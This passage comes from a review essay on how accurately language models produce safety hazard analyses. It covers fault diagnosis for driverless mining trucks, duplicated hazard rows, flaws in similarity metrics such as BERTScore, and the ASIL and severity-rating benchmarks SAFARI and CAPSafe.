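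Whether that cause is new is debatable. An earlier expert analysis listed missing quality checks and attributed them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for contrary evidence. Nair and colleagues classify their version as confusion over who is responsible, but the user they describe skips the check because the planning is automated, which sounds a lot like automation bias. If specialists can draw the line between two causes in different places, they will sometimes disagree over whether a model has named the right one.

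Other recent evidence is less favourable but also less detailed. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of scenarios were "semantically valid", though a scenario could presumably fail that test without containing a false cause. The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, an undated trade article about a tool called HAZOP.AI, reports that better prompts improved the results dramatically within a week but never removed a minor degree of hallucination. Its examples include a failure that wasn't credible and a conclusion the model could not have reached from the information it had. Such a conclusion may still be true, even though the analysis doesn't support it.

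### Diagnosing trucks that have already failed

None of these studies could check a proposed cause against what went wrong, because nothing had gone wrong yet. Fault diagnosis allows that check. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested fault diagnosis on software for driverless mining trucks, using 12 past incidents for which the engineers already had a fix.

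For each incident, a group of agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 received the original ticket, the recording from the truck and the code from just before the repair. Several agents worked separately, each with its own method, and the system merged their explanations into a ranked list. Two engineers from the software team then compared the top three explanations with the repair. They accepted an explanation if it identified the defect well enough for someone to make a fix in the right place.

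The top three explanations named the right file in 10 of the 12 cases, but the two engineers accepted the stated cause less often. One accepted at least one explanation in nine cases, and the other did so in only four. In three cases the agents pointed to a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted any of the explanations, because the mechanism was wrong. A hazard list that named only the faulty part would have looked correct in those three cases.

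One incident shows how easily a failure can be attributed to the wrong cause. A truck was supposed to stop at a ramp edge that stood for a forbidden drop-off, but in some runs it drove onto it. The person who filed the ticket had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The speed did matter, but because the truck's software checked for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. The brief excess turned that check off, so the software didn't detect the edge.

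Seegers and colleagues ran a single agent for comparison. It followed the reporter's theory in the ticket and gave three explanations about braking, none of which pointed to the right code. In the larger system, most agents were given only the symptoms, not the reporter's theory, and one of these agents found the real defect. The system still ranked that defect third because it gave higher scores to explanations that several agents had reached independently. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be cautious about prompts that mention a suspected cause, and about treating agreement between several runs of a model as proof.

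The success rates don't carry over to hazard analysis. Diagnosis looks for the cause of one failure that is known to have happened and that left gigabytes of evidence. A hazard list can contain many genuine causes, most of which will never lead to an accident, and there is no recording to test them against. This makes it easier to write plausible entries and harder to detect the false ones.

The disagreement between the two engineers is relevant to hazard lists. They had the repair in front of them and used the same five-point scale, yet they gave the same score to only 31% of the explanations. They differed largely in strictness, since the second engineer accepted nothing that the first had rejected. With only one of them, the study would have reported either 75% or 33%. Reviewers of a hazard list have no repair to consult, and an error rate from a single reviewer, or from a group that had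 to reach consensus, could be off by a similar amount.

### Made-up standards and incidents

There is less evidence about false citations than about any other kind of causal error. Tetteh and colleagues treat them as a familiar fault of AI-assisted safety tools, which they say may cite a standard that "does not apply, or does not exist", but they don't count any. The other studies in this section don't count them either, and their tasks were unlikely to produce citations. Diemert and Weber asked about temperatures, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked for single-line entries with no room for a reference. The lack of counts therefore doesn't show that false citations are rare.

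There is some reason to expect models to invent clause numbers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the example of a model that spells correctly but makes up a person's date of birth because the date was missing from its training text. A clause number is similar, since nobody can work it out from general knowledge of the subject.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool searches the finished analysis for standards that nobody has verified. If any of the tool's checks reports an error, it won't produce a PDF or email the analysis until an engineer resolves the error or records a reason for overriding it, though the engineer can always open the working file. The search matches patterns in the text, so it can find the name of a standard but can't tell whether the clause supports the entry. A real aircraft standard cited in an analysis of a car would pass any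 test of whether the document exists, so someone has to open the standard and read the clause.

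## Does a longer list cover more hazards?

The length of a hazard list is a poor guide to its coverage, because an entry can be true and specific but repeat a hazard already listed. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a workflow that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes, but those rows could cover 200 different problems or 50. They had little industrial reference data to check the rows against, so they compared workflows with each other and relied on expert opinion.

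### How one cause fills several rows

A list can get longer by repeating the same hazard under different categories. Many hazard templates have categories such as hardware, software and human error. A thermometer that reads too low is a hardware fault, but it also feeds wrong data to the software, and somebody should have noticed it. A model that fills in the template category by category can reasonably list it under all three. HAZOP guide words have the same effect. A partly shut valve belongs under "less flow" downstream and "more pressure" upstream, and again under "no flow" when it shuts completely.

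Here is an invented list for the water tank, with three rows in each of four categories. "Too hot" means scalding water, and "too cold" means water too cool to kill bacteria.

| | Category | Entry | Hazard and cause underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware | Thermometer fault leads to overheating | Too hot: thermometer reads low |
| 2 | Hardware | Heater switch sticks in the "on" position | Too hot: switch stuck on |
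| 3 | Hardware | Power supply failure stops the heater | Too cold: no power |
| 4 | Software | Controller overheats the water because of incorrect temperature data | Too hot: thermometer reads low |
| 5 | Software | Setpoint stored in the controller is too high | Too hot: setpoint too high |
| 6 | Software | "Heater off" command has no effect on the switch | Too hot: switch stuck on |
| 7 | Human error | Installer enters an excessive target temperature | Too hot: setpoint too high |
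| 8 | Human error | Technician overlooks a thermometer that reads low | Too hot: thermometer reads low |
| 9 | Human error | Someone turns off the heater's supply | Too cold: no power |
| 10 | Wear | Thermometer drifts and under-reports the temperature | Too hot: thermometer reads low |
| 11 | Wear | Worn switch contacts weld together | Too hot: switch stuck on |
| 12 | Wear | Corroded wiring cuts power to the heater | Too cold: no power |

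The twelve rows contain four distinct pairs of hazard and cause, so eight rows are duplicates. The closed outlet is still missing. If a reference analysis contained these four pairs plus the closed outlet, the list would cover four of the five, the same as a four-row list without the duplicates.

Some of the merging is debatable. An engineer might want to keep row 10, because drift calls for recalibrating the thermometer and a break calls for replacing it. A reader who also treated the welded contacts and the corroded wiring as separate causes would count seven pairs instead of four. Anyone counting duplicates has to choose a level of detail first and apply it consistently.

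### When to keep a repeated entry

Suppose the designers add an independent cut-off that disconnects the heater at 75 °C. In normal use, it protects people if the thermometer reads low. But once a year, a technician disables the cut-off for maintenance and leaves the heater running. The same thermometer fault can then lead to the same scald, so the technician needs another safeguard, such as a temporary gauge on the tank. The rows for normal use and maintenance have the same hazard and cause, but deleting the maintenance row would lose that extra safeguard.

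Before deleting a row, a reviewer should check whether the remaining row's safeguards would also work in the circumstances the deleted row describes. The same safeguards would work for rows 1 and 4, because both rows describe the same bad reading in the same operating mode. If the software team reads only its own part of the list, a cross-reference there to row 1 would work as well as a second entry.

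### Counts that depend on the template

The length of a list often depends on how the study was set up. Raeisdanaei and colleagues got 50 unsafe commands because they asked for 50. Tetteh and colleagues report between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, but their method has four slots for each command, so the total depends heavily on how many commands the model named. The ammonia-plant HAZOP in *ChemE-as-Code* has 72 scenarios for 67 deviations, only slightly more than one each. Splitting a plant section in two would probably lengthen such a worksheet even if nobody identified a new hazard.

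Nobody seems to have published a proper count of duplicates in hazard lists from language models. The radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues comes closest. Experts excluded 44 of the 190 proposed failures, and removing duplicates cut the remaining 146 to 79, so up to 67 of the 146 (46%) were duplicates. The figure pools lists from several models and prompts, and some of the 67 may have repeated earlier expert analyses, so a single list would probably have a lower duplication rate.

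### What product-safety experts thought

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2024), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, tested ChatGPT on six kinds of consumer product with a history of recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. They used GPT-3.5 in November 2023, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do. For each product, they asked ChatGPT for the ways it could fail or injure someone, then an FMEA table, then ways to reduce the risks, and finally guidance for designers, users and regulators.

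Thirteen product-safety professionals returned 24 assessments on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). None of them assessed the bath toys.

| Part of the output | Mean score |
|---|---|
| List of failures: completeness | 3.38 |
| List of failures: accuracy | 3.25 |
| Risk reduction: accuracy | 3.25 |
| Risk reduction: completeness | 3.13 |
| Guidance for users | 3.13 |
| Guidance for designers | 2.71 |
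| Severity grades | 2.58 |
| Guidance for regulators | 2.46 |
| Likelihood grades | 2.35 |
| Detection grades (how hard the fault is to notice) | 2.30 |

Brainstorming scored highest, at 3.38, which is only a little above "good". The small gaps mean little because there were so few volunteers and they disagreed so much. The gap between the list of failures and the numerical grades is wider, and it holds for all three kinds of grade.

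The completeness score also reflects the experts' impressions, because they had no reference analysis to compare the lists with. Many were surprised at how many failures ChatGPT listed. Careful readers can also disagree about whether a list covers something even when they agree on what it contains. One expert complained that the fire-extinguisher list failed to identify the pressure vessel, but in a later comparison Collier and colleagues credited the same model with listing an exploding vessel. The expert presumably wanted the vessel treated as a separate component with its own kinds of damage.

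The experts also found the guidance too general. One wrote that the hammer advice would make as much sense for a "steak, car or airplane", which is very close to the substitution test. Others said that some answers paraphrased each other, though nobody counted them. When the researchers later told ChatGPT to focus on safety, some rows of its table listed "None" for both the hazard and the injury.

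Asking for more sometimes uncovered new hazards. When the researchers told ChatGPT to go through a dehumidifier component by component, it added a cracked housing, poor ventilation, a seized motor and an obstructed fan blade. For fire extinguishers, it added a misleading pressure gauge, a leaking hose, a sticking valve and caked powder. But new prompts could also cause it to drop hazards. In some later runs, it left out that damp in a dehumidifier can lead to mould and respiratory illness. When it listed hazards for one type of hammer at a time, it sometimes omitted the head coming off, a fault that has led to recalls.

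Combining several models' lists helped too, but at a poor rate. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity and recorded which failures each one mentioned. Their comparison for bath toys has 11 failures. GPT-3.5 mentioned seven of them, GPT-4 six, Copilot nine and Perplexity five, which makes 27 mentions in all but only ten different failures. Someone who already had Copilot's nine would have gained one more, a body part caught by suction, from the other 18. All four missed leaking battery acid. (Research on why models' outputs resemble each other comes later.)

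### Similar wording, invalid scenarios

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park, Oh and Ma gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant diagram and standard prompt, then compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. The abstract doesn't give Gemini's own validity rate, but a rate between 19% and 37% would mean roughly 7 to 13 valid scenarios per worksheet.

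The similarity score is an F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's output matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference the output matches). If Lee and colleagues had matched whole scenarios, 86% would mean that the models found most of what the expert found, which is hard to reconcile with so few valid scenarios. A score based on wording would fit both results, but this is a guess, because the abstract doesn't name the measure. Hazard researchers do use such measures. *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (2025) graded descriptions of building-site hazards with one called BERTScore.

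Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, explain how it works. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. The program finds the most similar reference word for each word in the new text and averages those similarities to get the precision, P. It repeats this from the reference's side to get the recall, R. Then

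F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

This method recognizes "consumers prefer imported cars" as a paraphrase of "people like foreign cars", a similarity that simple word matching often misses. No step checks whether the event described could happen.

Two nearly identical sentences can state opposite deviations. Take these three:

- "The inlet valve sticks open, so the pressure in the tank rises."
- "The inlet valve sticks shut, so the pressure in the tank falls."
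- "Overpressure follows if the feed valve jams in the open position."

The first and third sentences describe the same problem, which a HAZOP team would record under "more pressure". The second belongs under "less pressure". Tetteh and colleagues match entries from different models with a simple rule. They ignore small words such as "the", divide the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and accept a match above 0.4. The first two sentences share five of nine words, which gives 0.56, so the rule would match them although they describe opposite problems. The first and third share two of twelve, which gives 0.17, so the rule would not match them although they describe the same problem.

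Embeddings catch more paraphrases than word overlap does, and when Tetteh and colleagues tried them, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points higher. They treat the higher rate as an upper bound, which is sensible, because embeddings also tend to put opposites close together. In *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021), a translation that replaced "happiness" with "anger" still got a BERTScore of 0.85. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about grants scored 0.96 against a version with two harmless extra words and 0.98 against a negated version.

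Those are single examples, but a broader test gave a similar result. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) examined eleven embedding models, some of them from 2025 and 2026. On average, pairs of sentences with the same sentiment were only 0.003 to 0.064 more similar than pairs with opposite sentiment. A simple classifier could still identify the sentiment from the same embeddings with up to 91.3% accuracy, so the embeddings contained information about sentiment that barely affected the similarity score. Sentiment differs from the direction of a deviation, so a test with "more flow" and "less flow" would be better evidence.

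A raw percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts would score. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compared random pairs of comments and found an average similarity of 0.924 with one embedding model and 0.111 with another. A score of 0.86 would therefore be below average for unrelated comments with the first model but very high with the second. With the first model, a measure of how alike the comments were also rose with length, from 0.904 for the first ten words of each comment to 0.968 for the first 150. A wordier hazard list could likewise look closer to the reference because of its length.

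Zhang and colleagues correct for the narrow range of scores by rescaling. They measure the average score b for random pairs of sentences and convert each raw score to (score − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.86 would become 0.30. They also point out that the narrow range doesn't affect the ranking of systems, which is what they designed BERTScore for. Their rankings of translation systems agreed well with human judgement. But translations of one sentence are all meant to have the same meaning, while two HAZOP worksheets for one plant will share equipment names and guide words even if they list different hazards.

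Counts of safeguards have a similar weakness. Gemini also offered the most safeguards, 1.79 per deviation, but across the four models the safeguards were heavily weighted towards procedures, which depend on people following them. When Collier and colleagues sorted ChatGPT's 114 suggestions, 63 would eliminate the hazard, 17 would guard against it and 34 relied on warnings or training. That mix looks better, but a suggestion about design can still be empty. Their experts found "use high quality materials", for example, too vague to use.

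A simple check on the 86% would be to swap every "more" with "less" and every "open" with "shut" in the expert's own worksheet, then score the result against the original. If the reversed worksheet also scored above 86%, a high score would be no evidence that the scenarios were right. Measuring coverage takes more work, because engineers would have to match the scenarios by meaning, count each expert scenario once even if several rows restated it, and list any expert scenarios that no row covered.

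## Can the severity ratings be trusted?

Severity ratings from language models can be trusted only after someone has checked them. In a test on 1,000 industrial cases, the most accurate model chose the same safety class as the engineers 53% of the time, and the least accurate did so 13% of the time. Models are better at ranking hazards by severity, but ranking is an easier task and doesn't show how much protection a hazard needs.

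The product-safety experts in the study by Collier and colleagues thought less of ChatGPT's numerical grades than of its list of failures, but these were opinions about an old model. Other researchers have since compared ratings with an answer key.

### From three grades to one letter

In a car's HARA, severity runs from S0 (no injury) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injury) and exposure from E0 (practically never) to E4 (often). Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control, which means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm). A higher number is always worse, so C3 is the least controllable class. A zero for any of the three means that the case needs no ASIL. For everything else ISO 26262 has a table, and adding the three numbers gives the same results:

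| Severity + exposure + controllability | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 10 | ASIL D |

Above a total of 6, each extra point raises the rating by one letter, whichever grade it comes from, so errors can cancel out. A model that puts severity one class too high and controllability one class too low still gets the right letter.

The final step takes no judgement, and a spreadsheet can do it. The three grades are harder to assign, especially controllability, which depends on speeds, distances, road conditions and how quickly people react.

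### Too high, too low and too sure

Engineers build unnecessary safeguards when a severity rating is too high, and may leave out necessary ones when it is too low.

Overconfidence means being more certain than one's accuracy justifies, which is a separate fault from rating hazards too high. Someone who claims to be 90% sure of each of 100 ratings and gets 60 right is overconfident, whether the other 40 are too high, too low or a mixture. Someone who writes ASIL D where B was correct, but calls it a guess until somebody measures the distance to the pedestrian, has rated the hazard too high without being overconfident.

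A typical worksheet has a column for the severity rating, such as "C3", but none for how sure the analyst was, so it is hard to tell a confident rating from an unsure one.

### One malfunction in many situations

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, SAFARI, from the records of real car projects, in which certified safety engineers had written the analyses during workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. A senior engineer settled the rest.

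All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force. They differ in manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, other road users, speeds and distances. The researchers kept 1,000 cases for testing and ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Each of the nine models ran with two prompts, for a total of 18 configurations. The "few-shot" prompt included three similar cases with the engineers' answers. The "chain-of-thought" prompt included the same cases and an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering.

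The models first described the hazardous event, the hazard and the persons at risk. Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored these descriptions against the engineers' versions from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. With few-shot prompts, every model scored at least 0.956 for covering the persons at risk. The best score for the chain of causes and its grounding in the scenario was 0.200.

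The two numbers differ sharply, but both can mislead. The type of road user is one of the input fields, so a model can score well on persons at risk largely by copying that field. The score would be more impressive if the models had inferred who might be in the way.

Another problem with the 0.200 is that Wu and colleagues don't give the formula for the rescaling. If they divided each mark by five, the lowest possible score would be 0.2, yet some configurations averaged 0.183 or 0.185. If they subtracted one and divided by four, a score of 0.2 would correspond to an average mark of 1.8. A third possibility is that they divided by five, nearly every answer got the lowest mark, and a few unusable answers got zero. That would explain why several of the best scores are 0.197, 0.198 and 0.200, but the measure would then barely distinguish a weak description from a terrible one. On any of these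 readings, the judge thought the grounding was poor, but 0.2 doesn't mean "one-fifth correct".

The researchers also checked the judge against certified engineers on 180 outputs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 for causal grounding to 0.95 for the safety goal, where 1 would mean an identical order. To test whether a Qwen judge was biased towards answers from Qwen models, they had GPT-5.5 mark a sample of those answers too, and found almost the same agreement with the experts. This is good evidence that the judge ranks answers much as engineers do, but weaker evidence that its scores are at the right level, because a judge that gave every answer one mark too few would still produce a perfect correlation.

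### Simple rules as a competitor

In the rating task, the models graded exposure, severity and controllability, and the researchers derived the ASIL from those grades. A wrong ASIL therefore comes from a wrong grade, not from a model misreading the table that converts grades to ASILs.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a few fixed rules that need no language model:

- *Severity* is S3 if the other road user is a pedestrian, cyclist or similar. Otherwise it depends on the difference in speed, from S0 for no difference to S3 for 30 km/h or more.
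- *Exposure* is E4 on urban roads and highways and E3 in car parks, minus one class in bad weather or poor visibility.
- *Controllability* is C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a set safe distance, and C0 in every other case.

The scores below are macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

| | Simple rules | Best model result | Configurations that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
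| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

The crude rule for controllability can't produce C1 or C3, so it gets every case with those ratings wrong. It still outperformed 13 of the 18 configurations, including all nine that used chain-of-thought.

The best model result on each grade beat the rules, so a good model with a good prompt can improve on them. GPT-5.5 had the best results on severity, controllability and ASIL, and a Qwen model had the best result on exposure.

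### Why plain accuracy flatters

Accuracy, the share of cases that a rater gets right, can be misleadingly high when one class is much more common than the others, and the ratings in SAFARI are skewed towards QM.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, 60 are QM, 20 are ASIL A, 15 are ASIL B and 5 are ASIL C. A rater who labels every case QM without reading it is 60% accurate but misses all 40 cases that need special safety measures.

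Macro-F1 exposes this. The researcher works out an F1 score for each class, combining precision and recall as described earlier, and then takes the plain average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For QM, the lazy rater has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 1 ÷ (0.60 + 1) = 0.75.

The other three classes score zero, so the macro-F1 is 0.75 ÷ 4, or about 0.19.

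The same thing happens in the published results. These are the ASIL scores for five of the nine models:

| Model | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, with written reasoning | Macro-F1, few-shot | Macro-F1, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.415 | 0.214 | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.312 | 0.377 | 0.217 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.253 | 0.358 | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.387 | 0.446 | 0.259 | 0.202 |
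| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.237 | 0.533 | 0.178 | 0.247 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy but lowered macro-F1 for GPT-5.4-mini and both DeepSeek models, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reasoning had helped.

Much of this is because the models with written reasoning more often rated cases "QM", which means they need no protection beyond ordinary quality management. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the most demanding class that engineers assigned in the benchmark, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

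This result compares prompts that ask for visible reasoning with prompts that don't. Some of the models reason internally under either prompt, so the result doesn't show that thinking harms ratings. When asked for written reasoning, eight of the nine models, all except GPT-5.5, estimated more accurately how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. But severity and controllability scores fell for all nine.

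### A lost slope and a pedestrian

Wu and colleagues describe two errors in detail. The first is in the rear-end collision discussed earlier, where the model left out the downhill slope and 33-metre gap that the engineers had included and put the car on a "straight urban road".

It is unclear whether the model's input included the slope. The printed scenario gives the type of road, the two speeds and the separation, but doesn't mention a hill. The full records have a field for road layout, so the slope may have been in the input and left out of the printed summary. The word "straight" isn't in the printed scenario either, so the model took it from a field that the summary omits, picked it up from one of the three examples, or made it up. If the slope wasn't in the input, the engineers' version contains a fact that no model could have supplied, and it would be unfair to mark the model down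 for omitting it, though the loss of the 33 metres is a fair criticism either way.

The other error concerns the case that introduced the ASIL earlier, with a car slowing from 40 km/h and a vulnerable road user 33 metres ahead. The engineers' grades were S3, E4 and C1:

3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is ASIL B.

The model agreed on severity and exposure but chose C3:

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

One grade changed the result by two letters. Wu and colleagues think the model focused on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the distance available or for the car already slowing.

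A rough calculation shows why controllability is hard to rate. Suppose the fault accelerates the car at 2 m/s² until the driver reacts, and the brakes then slow it at 5 m/s². At 40 km/h the car covers 11.1 metres a second. If the driver takes one second to react, the car travels about 12 metres before braking and 17 metres while braking, and stops after 29 metres, just short of the pedestrian. If the driver takes a second and a half, the car needs 39 metres to stop and reaches the crossing point at about 27 km/h.

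The accelerations are invented, and the pedestrian might also step back. A driver who is already slowing down probably has a foot on or near the brake, which supports the shorter time and the engineers' C1. But half a second separates a near miss from a collision, so a cautious engineer might have argued for a higher class. C3 would be right if more than one driver in ten failed to avoid the harm, but this calculation doesn't show how many drivers would react in time.

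A shallow analysis can lead to a bad controllability rating. A rater can tell that a car hitting a pedestrian is severe without knowing anything about the particular car, but needs the speed, the gap and the slope to grade controllability. The models tended to leave these details out of their descriptions.

### What the benchmark can't show

Because SAFARI holds the malfunction constant, a model can't raise its score by recognizing that brake failure is serious and a broken radio isn't, so the scores depend on how well it assesses the situation. But this also makes SAFARI a poor guide to performance on a whole HARA, which covers steering, braking, airbags and much else. On a mixed set, models might score better because the malfunction itself would help indicate the rating, or worse because they would have to identify the malfunctions first.

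No case in SAFARI has an expert rating of D. Every D from a model is therefore too high, and the benchmark can't test whether models recognize the cases that need the most protection. The missing class may also lower the scores slightly. Common software for macro-F1 includes a class in the average if a model uses it even once, and scores it zero if no reference case belongs to it. If that happened here, averaging over only the four classes the experts used would raise the best result from 0.261 to about 0.33, which is still low.

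The engineers may also have followed house conventions. Both printed cases have a separation of 33 metres, and one compares it with a "safe distance", so the teams may have had a rule of thumb linking distance to controllability. A model might not work out such a rule from three examples, in which case part of the gap would come from unfamiliarity with local practice. A model used in a real project would face the same difficulty.

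### A gate, a loom and a driverless vehicle

For machinery, the standard ISO 13849-1 has a rating similar to the ASIL, called the required performance level. Engineers set it by judging whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. The level runs from a (lowest) to e (highest) and specifies how reliable a safety function has to be. For a serious injury, it starts at c and rises one step if exposure is frequent and another if people can hardly avoid the hazard.

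Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT (GPT-4-Turbo) assess four kinds of machine and compared the results with published ratings from a German institute for occupational safety. The model is now well out of date, but its errors are instructive because one rating was too high and the other too low.

ChatGPT rated the crushing hazard for a motorized gate at level d, while the published rating was c. Iyenghar suggests that the severity of the possible injury influenced ChatGPT's rating. That can't be the whole explanation under the standard's scheme, because the published c already assumes a serious injury, which is the highest severity available. A rater can reach d only by judging that people are often in the gap or can't get out of the way, or by ignoring the scheme.

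ChatGPT first gave the correct rating, d, to the hazard of a driverless factory transport vehicle hitting a worker. When given a second prompt to reassess the hazards with measures such as better obstacle detection and emergency stops in place, it lowered the rating to c, and the human experts had to change it back to d.

A similar second prompt had corrected the rating for the gate. ChatGPT reconsidered the hazard with pressure-sensitive edges fitted and lowered its rating from d to c, which matched the published answer. The same kind of question produced a right answer for the gate and a wrong one for another machine. For a weaving machine that can crush an operator's fingers, ChatGPT correctly gave a rating of d both before and after.

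The question may be at fault. If the level specifies how reliable the obstacle detection must be, fitting obstacle detection is no reason to lower it. Iyenghar describes the published ratings as assuming that the safety functions are in place, which makes this less clear. The published rating of c for the gate is based on people being near the closing edge only briefly and being able to step away, whereas ChatGPT seems to have chosen c because the gate had a sensor. As with the water-heater answers, a reviewer who looked only at the final letter would have missed this difference in reasoning.

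Iyenghar reports complete agreement with the published ratings after expert feedback. This was inevitable because the procedure was to compare the output with those ratings, adjust the prompts and repeat until the two matched. The result shows that an expert who already has the ratings can steer a chatbot towards them, but nobody has them for a new machine.

The starting accuracy is more informative, but it is based on only a handful of hazards, and the arithmetic isn't reliable. For the gate, the paper lists two hazards, with errors of one level and zero levels. The average error is therefore 0.5 levels, but the paper reports 0.67, and it gives the initial accuracy as both 50% and 33%. The experts' average mark of 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy needs similar caution, because it reflects their confidence in output they had helped to correct, and the panel included people from the company where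 Iyenghar works.

### Ordering hazards and grading them

The best result for language models comes from work on household robots. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 separately rate the severity of each of 41 causes of harm, such as wiping a hot stove burner, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94.

The researchers averaged the scores and divided them into low, moderate (from 4), high (from 7) and severe (from 8.5). Then they drew 30 pairs of hazards, each pair from two different levels, and asked three colleagues which hazard was worse. The majority agreed with the models' order in 28 of the 30 pairs (93.3%).

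That is a good score, since guessing would get about 15. But the sample is small, and the result is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 98%. Half the pairs came from non-adjacent levels, which should make them easier, and no pair came from within a single level. When Farag and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge every pair of hazards from different levels, its judgments matched the order 84% of the time.

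Agreement about order says little about whether a hazard is in the right class. Suppose that two raters score the same three hazards and that someone applies the CAPSafe cut-offs:

| Hazard | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greasy floor | 2 (low) | 4 (moderate) |
| Hot pan | 5 (moderate) | 7 (high) |
| Gas leak | 8 (high) | 10 (severe) |

These two invented raters put the hazards in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but they disagree on the class of every hazard. If they chose safeguards by class, they would fit different ones in the kitchen.

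For some purposes, a model's severity ratings only need to put the hazards in the right order. A team with 200 entries and one afternoon could sensibly use the ranking to choose where to start, as long as it didn't ignore the bottom of the list. An ASIL has to be correct in itself, because each letter brings its own requirements.

A high correlation between Claude's and DeepSeek's ratings doesn't show that the ratings are accurate either, because both models could be wrong in the same way about which household accidents do the most harm. The three human judges provide a useful check, but they all worked for the researchers' organization and were also giving opinions. Comparing the ratings with injury records would be a stronger test.

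The two benchmarks conflict less than it appears from their headline numbers. Farag and colleagues asked only how bad the harm would be, and severity was also the grade on which models scored highest in SAFARI, with a macro-F1 of 0.514 against 0.216 for controllability. These two scores are only loosely comparable, because macro-F1 depends on the number of classes and how rare they are. But the gap fits the idea that models can use general knowledge to judge how bad an injury is and have more trouble judging whether somebody could avoid it in a particular place.

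CAPSafe also shows that models can differ in the direction of their errors when their overall accuracy is similar. In another part of the benchmark, models judged 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions:

| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe actions identified | Safe actions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 88.2% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 78.4% | 89.6% |

Gemini missed almost no unsafe actions but rated nearly a quarter of the safe ones as unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated more than a fifth of the unsafe ones as safe. Because the models err in different directions, moving every rating up or down a class would be the wrong way to correct for bias.

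### How sure was the model?

These studies show that ratings are often wrong. They provide less evidence about overconfidence, because their reported results compare ratings with reference answers or people's judgements, rather than comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it was right. An unqualified "ASIL D" that should have been B looks overconfident, but no figure from SAFARI, CAPSafe or Iyenghar's machinery cases shows by how much, or whether the models would have expressed doubt if asked.

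The missing test is called calibration. A rater is well calibrated if about 90% of the ratings it makes with 90% confidence are right, about 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence are right, and so on. If the most accurate configuration in SAFARI, at 53%, had reported 90% confidence in every answer, it would have been overconfident by 37 percentage points. If it had reported 53% confidence each time, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy, but it would still have been wrong in nearly half the cases.

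The second rater would be no more accurate, and a constant 53% confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which ratings to check. If a model instead gave 95% confidence to the ratings it got right and 40% to the ones it got wrong, engineers could concentrate on the low-confidence ratings. Tetteh and colleagues want safety tools to attach a confidence level to every finding, which would be useful only if the level were lower for findings that are more likely to be wrong.

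SAFARI would be convenient for testing this. Researchers could ask each model for a probability for each possible grade of controllability, group the answers by the probability of the chosen grade, and calculate what share of each group matched the engineers' grades. They would want to separate ratings that were too high from those that were too low, since a model might give low probabilities to its D ratings and a high probability to a wrong QM.

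## Why do language models write lists like this?

Most of the proposed explanations come from research on poems, jokes and trivia questions, and few people have tested them on hazard analysis. The explanations concern the model's training text, its later tuning, the facts in the prompt and the form the model has to fill in. Several could apply to the same list, which might be generic because of the training text and repetitive because of the form.

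### What people usually write

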